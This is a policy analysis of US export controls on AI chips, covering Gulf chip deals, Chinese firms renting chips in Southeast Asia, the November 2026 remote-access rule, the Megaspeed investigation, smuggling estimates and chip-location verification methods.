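The rule approves G42 and Core42 only temporarily. BIS expects both to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Moving a headquarters might be enough, or BIS might want American owners. The law firm expects the rule to become a template for other partners. Four days after the rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion rule.

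Besides AI policy, BIS cites the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as reasons for this treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the decision to Washington's strategy toward Iran. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics worry Chinese companies could rent the computing power.

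It is harder to trace how many chips have been delivered than how many were promised. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The main new project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building on the Abu Dhabi campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

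### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would first sell Humain 18,000 GB300 chips and might supply several hundred thousand over five years. The US gave its approval six months later, with security and reporting conditions that BIS would oversee. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company will not buy Huawei equipment.

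AMD's MI355X chips are already running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October 2026, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain plans to install the first of them in late 2026 and newer Rubin systems in 2027, and it estimates the total at about 27,000 chips. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

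Humain therefore owns data centres whose main users may be American. Its partners include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and xAI as well as the chipmakers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Saudi Arabia has also promised, but only in general terms, to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, while the UAE has specifically promised to match its own data centres with American ones.

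Qatar reached a similar agreement in November 2026. The United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company QAI and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

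### Does dependence give Washington influence over training?

Supporters of these exports argue that a country whose AI runs on American chips will have to heed the US government. The Gulf agreements partly support this. G42 removed Chinese equipment, Humain gave up Huawei, and the UAE promised to pay for American data centres, because all of them wanted chips that only American companies could supply in large numbers.

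These concessions are about suppliers, customers and money. None of the announced conditions covers how developers train models, including what data they use, which dangerous abilities they test for or when they have to stop. The US government could ask for such terms, but it has mostly used its bargaining power to seek other concessions.

American chips do not themselves impose terms on developers, who can use an Nvidia processor to train a safe model or an unsafe one. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips under Chinese law. In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and run on hardware from the American company Cerebras. They later released a version that did not start from a Chinese model, but the original shows that a country can buy American hardware and still build on Chinese models. Full-stack packages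 might prevent this, but buyers do not have to take every layer.

Washington's leverage is also stronger before a sale than after it. If BIS stopped exports to the UAE, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. The country would lose future chips, spare parts and support, and that loss would hurt more each year as newer hardware improved. A cut-off is therefore a serious threat to a government planning five gigawatts of data centers, but it would take effect too slowly to stop a training run that finishes in three months.

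The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out a wider range of penalties in its November 2026 rule on remote access. It may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS could use similar threats to influence training, but so far it has tied them to Chinese access.

Washington has more direct control over data centres abroad when American companies operate them. US authorities can give orders to Microsoft or OpenAI wherever their servers are, and the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 showed how quickly such orders can take effect. But this power comes from jurisdiction over the company and would exist whatever chips it used. The demand that G42 become American suggests that officials do not think its dependence on Nvidia gives them enough control.

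Using the power to cut off chips also gives foreign buyers a reason to look for alternatives. They have to worry about the supplier as well as the government. After Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia that the company's troubles threatened. The United States also depends on customers that finance American data centres and host American companies' equipment, so an administration that wants the investment may hesitate to carry out a threat to stop the chips.

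### Could the deals move frontier training abroad?

A cluster large enough to make a country dependent on American technology may also be large enough to train a frontier model. Humain's figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate:

| Project | Power | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 megawatts | 64,000 |
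| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 gigawatt | 320,000 |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | 1.6 million |

If these chips were GB300s and ran as efficiently as Reflection AI's did when it trained Beam, the first phase could match the estimated training computation of Grok 4 in nine or ten months, and the complete Stargate cluster would take about two. Frontier training runs will require more computation by the time the campus is finished, but the project would clearly be big enough for frontier work in the near term.

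G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export, which suggests that much of the capacity will serve users instead of training models. However, an operator can switch many of the chips between the two jobs. The July 2026 rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion rule's 7% location limit or its ban on the largest training runs.

Planned chip exports do not yet appear large enough to move much of America's AI computing power abroad. If all 300,000 chips for Qatar were B300s, they would match the 16-bit speed of about 680,000 H100s, or roughly 6% of the American stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The UAE's larger plans matter more, particularly when chips are scarce.

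Matching investment only partly addresses this worry. Suppose the United States has 72 of every 100 units of the world's compute, and the UAE adds ten units at home and pays for ten more in America. The American total rises to 82 out of 120, but the American share falls from 72% to 68%. The result is worse if the Emirati money pays for data centres that other investors would have built anyway.

The two goals conflict. The US has reason to approve large clusters in the Gulf and keep supplying new chips if it wants influence over the region's AI, but it has reason to keep those clusters small or limit what they train if it wants the most dangerous or valuable training to happen on American soil and under American law. Using American operators reduces the conflict because they remain under US law, but another government still controls the buildings and the power supply.

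A Senate resolution in November 2025 called for the most powerful models to be built in the United States. Such resolutions are not binding, even if the Senate adopts them, so an approved American company can still choose between Texas and Abu Dhabi largely on the price of electricity and the speed of construction.

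## Chinese companies using American chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on American chips without importing them. It can rent the chips in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. American export law mostly allowed this until November 2026.

### Why renting was legal

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in early 2026 for a data centre in the state of Johor. The seller needed no licence, because Malaysia was not a restricted destination and the buyer was not Chinese. A developer in Hangzhou then rented the chips for three months, uploaded its code and data, trained a model and downloaded its weights. The chips stayed in Johor with the same owner, so nobody exported a chip to China.

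In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation, not the computer itself. This became a serious gap in the chip controls once the result could be a frontier model, because the controls exist largely to stop China from producing one.

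BIS made an exception for some uses in May 2025, when it warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer based in China would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that rented chips to a chatbot company could usually say it knew of no such plan.

### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

Owning chips abroad was legally riskier for a Chinese company than renting them. The 2023 rules covered sales anywhere in the world to companies with a parent in China, so if a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance ordered servers for delivery to Malaysia, the sale would have required a licence.

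The law became less clear in 2025, because the AI Diffusion rule had replaced the earlier requirements with a worldwide one that BIS then did not enforce. A seller could argue that neither the old requirements nor the new one was in effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on May 31, 2026, covering chip sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In November, it said the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent already applied, wherever the chips were going. The controls still did not cover renting. A subsidiary that needed a licence to buy 2,000 H100s could rent them from a Malaysian owner without one, so stricter treatment of purchases gave Chinese companies another reason to rent.

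### How much training happens abroad

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips there, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia and that the practice had grown since Washington restricted the H20 that April. The timing suggests that the controls were part of the reason.

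Practitioners gave a similar account at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from the conference for the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation. People there repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". Graylin concludes that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese developers use through offshore partners.

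This testimony comes from unnamed people and includes no figures. They also had a reason to complain about American policy, since they most often asked Washington to take Chinese companies off its restricted lists. But the claim is more believable because admitting to reliance on offshore Nvidia chips was against their interest, as it invited the rule that followed four months later.

It is harder to estimate how many American chips Chinese companies use in other countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, but the estimate does not separate the two. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. That would power about 200,000 chips at the 3.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia, but ByteDance may need some of that capacity for TikTok and ordinary cloud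 services.

Graylin thinks the controls do hamper Chinese developers, who are not getting around them cleanly to train frontier models. Access to chips through partners is less secure than ownership, and engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Critics of the controls reply that the controls should have prevented offshore training. These views can both be right, because a developer that rents chips abroad pays more and risks losing access but can still train its model.

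### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company spun off from the Chinese games company 7Road. It has reportedly bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). If those chips are as fast as H100s on average, their combined compute equals about 9% of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

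The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China, which would be illegal. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips, which was generally lawful at the time. American investigators have also looked at who owns Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If its ultimate parent was based in China, sellers would have needed licences to sell it advanced chips, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

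A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

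Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At the average price of Megaspeed's reported purchases, that would be about 23,000 chips. Some may have come from earlier orders or from resellers, so the imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. They do show that a supplier's private blacklist does not guarantee that a company will stop receiving its chips.

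Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead what it called a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

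Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning. Its investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

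On November 23, 2026, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the listing that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). According to one unconfirmed report, Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the listed companies, is an Alibaba subsidiary.

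Megaspeed bought a very large number of chips, two governments have investigated it, and Washington considers it a risk. Nobody has publicly proved that it sent chips to China. The planned census could show whether all 136,000 chips are in their racks, but not who has been using them.

Chris McGuire, the critic of the H200 sales, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The listing lacked a footnote that BIS often adds to cover goods made abroad, and nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced chips made anywhere. BIS probably has the better argument, because its November rule kept the foreign direct product rule in force worldwide for such chips.

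### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on remote access in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him a week after the release. The rule had been in preparation for some time, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

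The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before taking public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

BIS regulated how chips are used rather than declaring that renting one out is an export. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, another country in Country Group D:5, or Macau. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. The control also applies when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has. An operator in Johor that bought H100s for Malaysian banks would need a licence before renting a large number of them to Alibaba.

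BIS reviews these applications case by case, so an administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could approve many of them.

Several details determine how far the rule reaches:

- **Parent companies.** A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China. ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by signing the contract through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a middleman.
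- **Linked data centres.** Sites count together if their operators network them to share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. A company can't stay under the limit by dividing one training run among three connected buildings.
- **Recommender systems.** Commercial systems that suggest products or videos are exempt, because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. This matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations.
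- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide significant compute to these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

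Some examples show how these requirements fit together:

| Data centre buying new H100s | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Microsoft's, in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| Microsoft's, in Malaysia, renting 2,000 H100s to Alibaba | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan, renting 500 H100s to Alibaba and none to other Chinese companies | No |
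| Japanese-owned, in Japan, renting 2,000 H100s to ByteDance only to rank videos | No, because of the recommender exemption |

The remaining change concerns chip factories and packagers. A Chinese company could set up a design office in Singapore, order its own AI chips from TSMC and install them in Malaysia without buying anything from Nvidia. Factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country where AI chip exports require a licence. Data centres, foundries and exporters also have to check whether people or companies in China own or control their customers.

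### What a company can do below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 if calculated from its 16-bit speed, slightly less than the 15,832 that its 8-bit speed gives. Either way:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

This is less than half of what one company could have bought each year under the Diffusion rule's small-order exception. The limit is about 214 B300s, or roughly three full racks.

DeepSeek reported that training V3, its model of December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. On 758 H100s, which calculate at the same speed and have faster links, the same run would take up to 2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months. Counting operations instead gives a similar answer. V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and 758 H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit peak perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁷ a second:

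| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 214 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 months | 8.7 months |
| The Diffusion rule's threshold | 10²⁶ | 14 years | 22 years |
| Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 70 years | 110 years |

The B300s do worse because their high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and these figures are for 16-bit training. A developer would need about 14,000 H100s, nearly 19 times the limit, to finish 10²⁶ operations in nine months.

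The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier pretraining at any data centre that complies with it. It still allows one run the size of V3 every five or six months, as well as many smaller experiments.

A developer could also rent up to the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres. The chips would be of little use for a single pretraining run but better suited to reinforcement learning, which depends less on having the chips close together. The sites might count as "linked" if they sent model updates to each other, depending on how BIS interprets the definition. Ten sites would provide about 7,600 H100s, nearly as many chips as Reflection AI used in its reinforcement learning run for Beam, though Reflection's chips were much faster.

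The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary is unclear on this, referring to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS adds customers together, 20 small Chinese start-ups renting 40 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, although none of them could train a large model. If it counts each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of several Chinese companies without a licence, and those companies might be working together.

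The rule covers running models as well as training them. Graylin reports that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese AI labs, which earn little at home from text and general assistants. A lab that serves customers in Indonesia from Nvidia chips in Singapore could reach the limit without training anything there. Chinese labs may lose foreign revenue, or serve those customers from China, where chips are scarcer. The rule could therefore hurt their training by reducing their revenue as well as the number of chips they can rent.

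### Legal objections

Industry lawyers have focused on BIS's statements about past conduct. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of existing data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Operators signed contracts with these companies while BIS's published advice was that cloud computing fell outside the regulations. Penalising an operator for following that advice would be unfair and probably hard to defend in court, unless there was another violation, such as an unlicensed sale to a company with a Chinese parent.

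If an operator misses the 90-day deadline, BIS threatens to restrict future exports to it. BIS may have chosen this penalty because it has clearer legal authority to block a new sale than to order a foreign company to stop serving a customer. The threat is strong for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for an operator that already has enough chips and a long contract with a Chinese tenant.

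Congress could remove some of the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would put remote access explicitly under export-control law. The House passed it in January 2026. Supporters of this approach implicitly concede that existing law is a weak basis for regulating cloud services. BIS responds that it still regulates physical chips and has only added a condition on their use. That seems reasonable for new shipments, but less reasonable for chips that a Malaysian company bought years ago with no conditions attached.

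Morrison Foerster also suggests that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. An operator with several connected data centres may have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would make its network less efficient. Smaller operators also complain that in the five listed countries, Microsoft and Amazon can import chips without a licence while their local competitors have to wait for one.

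### Can BIS enforce it?

An inspector can count the servers in a data centre, but finding out who uses them is much harder. An operator can move a customer from 700 chips to 7,000 in minutes without touching any hardware, and the customer may be a Singapore company that resells its time to someone in Shenzhen. BIS would need contracts, billing records and probably network logs, and the companies that hold them would lose a tenant by reporting the Chinese user.

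BIS can share some of this work with sellers and operators, which now have to investigate their customers. The recommender exemption is likely to be the hardest part to check, because the same H100 can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and an operator may have no contractual right to see what its customer is running.

The government's record gives limited reassurance. The joint statement on Megaspeed lists 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but those cases are about shipments. The Entity List filing on Megaspeed came 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China.

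This suggests that staffing is only part of the problem. BIS had inspected Megaspeed and asked Nvidia for its sales records, but it did not use its main tool until a scandal forced it to, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

### The host countries

Singapore has cooperated with Washington on the Megaspeed case, taking part in the 2025 inspection and agreeing in November 2026 to continue talks. Its own investigation was about false declarations to suppliers, since renting chips to a Chinese company does not in itself break Singaporean law. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025. The requirement helps against smuggling, but it does not cover chips that stay in Johor and are used by a Chinese tenant.

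Both countries have good economic reasons to be reluctant to enforce the American rule. If CSIS's forecast is right, ByteDance alone would lease about 18% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. A government that enforced the rule strictly would turn away one of its largest customers, but if it ignored the rule, it would risk the import restrictions and lower export status that BIS has threatened for countries that tolerate evasion.

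Indonesia and Brazil also have ties with China to protect. Both were reportedly among the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, four months before BIS put the two countries on its list of five. Membership makes them less likely to enforce American policy out of loyalty, though it does not mean that either would help Chinese companies evade the rule.

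In return, Washington can offer the host countries American tenants to replace the Chinese ones. American cloud companies keep easy access to chips for their data centres there, so they could take over much of the space that Chinese tenants leave. Malaysia might then lose little income, but a larger share of its compute would be under American control. That would suit Washington but might worry a government that wants its own AI industry.

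### How to tell whether training has moved

The deadline for existing services is more than two months away, so there is little to measure yet. The number of licence applications would be a good early sign. If BIS receives very few, either Chinese companies are leaving, the operators are not reporting them, or offshore training was smaller than people at the Shanghai conference believed.

The rule's effect could be tested by comparing data centres in the same country that had large Chinese tenants before the rule with those that did not. If rents fell and empty space increased only at the first group, the rule would be the likely cause. Total power use would be a poor measure, because a new tenant could take over the same chips. Customs records would help show whether chip orders moved to countries outside the five, such as Japan or the Philippines, though the limit on Chinese customers applies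 there too.

The strongest evidence would come from the developers. Their technical reports sometimes name the chips used for training, and the annual reports of Alibaba and Tencent may reveal changes in foreign leases. If their next large models were trained on Huawei chips in China, or took noticeably longer to appear, that would suggest that they had lost access to American chips abroad. If the models were still trained on Blackwell chips that Washington has never approved for sale to China, the developers would have been renting under licence, renting in breach of the rule, or using smuggled hardware. Finding out which would require rental contracts and chip locations as well as technical reports.

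## Chip smuggling and ways to check where chips are

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much compute as the American developer xAI owned at the time. It covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

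### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one from cases of chips diverted from legal trade and one from the broker market in China.

The first estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Some sources give a dollar value instead of a number of chips, so Epoch AI assumes prices and a mix of chip models. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which gives about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

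Epoch AI then lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate is 530,000. Since 530,000 × 0.25 ≈ 130,000, this estimate implies that a little less than half of the alleged compute reached China.

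The estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any other assumption. With the same 130,000 H100-equivalents, a rate of 10% would give a total of 1.3 million, while a rate of 80% would give about 160,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The second estimate is possible because selling these chips is legal in China, so brokers advertise openly and outsiders can count the listings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate was that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

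Epoch AI borrowed this method. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and it assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

75 sellers × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

That is close to the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, when more of them were Blackwells.

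Over the whole period, the market method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two methods to reach 660,000. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the two methods make unrelated errors. Both rely on some of the same news investigations and may count some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

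Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed also account for almost 90% of the chips on the list of cases, and no court has ruled on either allegation. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, but the missing chips are not necessarily in China. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since connected them, so the list may count some chips twice.

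Trade data is a useful check because it does not depend on journalists or informants. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 each. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as two countries recording a shipment's origin differently. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents and trade data from a six-month period, and considers its count almost certainly too low.

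### The share of China's compute

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of all AI compute in China |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% |
| Central | 660,000 | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% |

The central total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents is higher than the 1.5 million implied by a one-tenth share of the world's 15 million, but Epoch AI gave the 15 million as a minimum.

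These shares help to separate smuggling from remote use, which Grunewald combined in the estimate of almost half of China's compute. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies were using roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in other countries. This calculation is rough because the two estimates may be based on different totals.

A smuggled chip adds less to frontier training if it ends up in a small cluster. One broker told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A developer with 300 H100s would need more than a year to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training. Larger orders matter much more for pretraining, and Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips. Small clusters can still run finished models and test ideas, so smuggling probably helps Chinese AI as a whole more than it helps the largest training runs.

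American policy also affects demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of them reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. Smugglers mostly sold Blackwells, though, so the H20 restriction cannot explain the whole trade.

### Three prosecutions

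US prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

| Case | Charge | Value | Chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Smuggling and unlawful exports | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 H100s thought to have reached China | Guilty plea in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | Conspiracy to divert servers to China | $2.5 billion | About 80,000, by Epoch AI's estimate | No trial yet |
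| Owner of a California technology company | Helping to smuggle servers | Over $300 million | Roughly 10,000 at the Super Micro price | Arrested in autumn 2026 |

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the California arrest. The Hao Global case is small but useful evidence because it includes a guilty plea and a chip count.

The Super Micro case matters most for the smuggling estimates. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two other people. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary. The only amount they specifically say reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025, but other passages in the charging document suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

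On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the case, a Chinese businessman whom they accuse of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The Justice Department said that some of the customers had ties to China's armed forces. It also alleges that one of Shao's companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

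Prosecution may deter other brokers, but it does not recover chips already running in China. The chips in the Super Micro case had been gone for about ten months before anyone was charged. Smuggling is also lucrative, since brokers can resell chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS enforces controls on thousands of kinds of goods, not just chips. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million, fewer than 600 staff and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which is about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every nine hours. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), even that increase would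 not fully close the gap in resources.

Informants could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. According to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who tell BIS about illegal exports, and sent it to the House.

Avellar and Grunewald propose shifting much of the checking to exporters and independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. They looked for checks that could start within about a year and grouped them by whether they establish where a chip is, who uses it, or what it is used for. They rated how well each check works using their own judgement rather than tests.

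### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records and confirm that the machines are running. These visits are expensive and hard to evade, but they can fail. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. A live video tour costs less, but a dishonest operator has more ways to fake it.

Another option is to have BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose a company claims to have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If BIS asks for 30, the chance that the company still has them all is:

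0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The company would therefore fail the test 96% of the time. If it had sold only 100 chips, it would fail 26% of the time, so the method is much better at catching large diversions than small ones. The disruption would be modest, since data centres already replace chips that break. The method would require a central register of who owns each chip, and no such register exists.

The cheapest continuous check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, so another machine without the key cannot answer in its place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means:

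distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres

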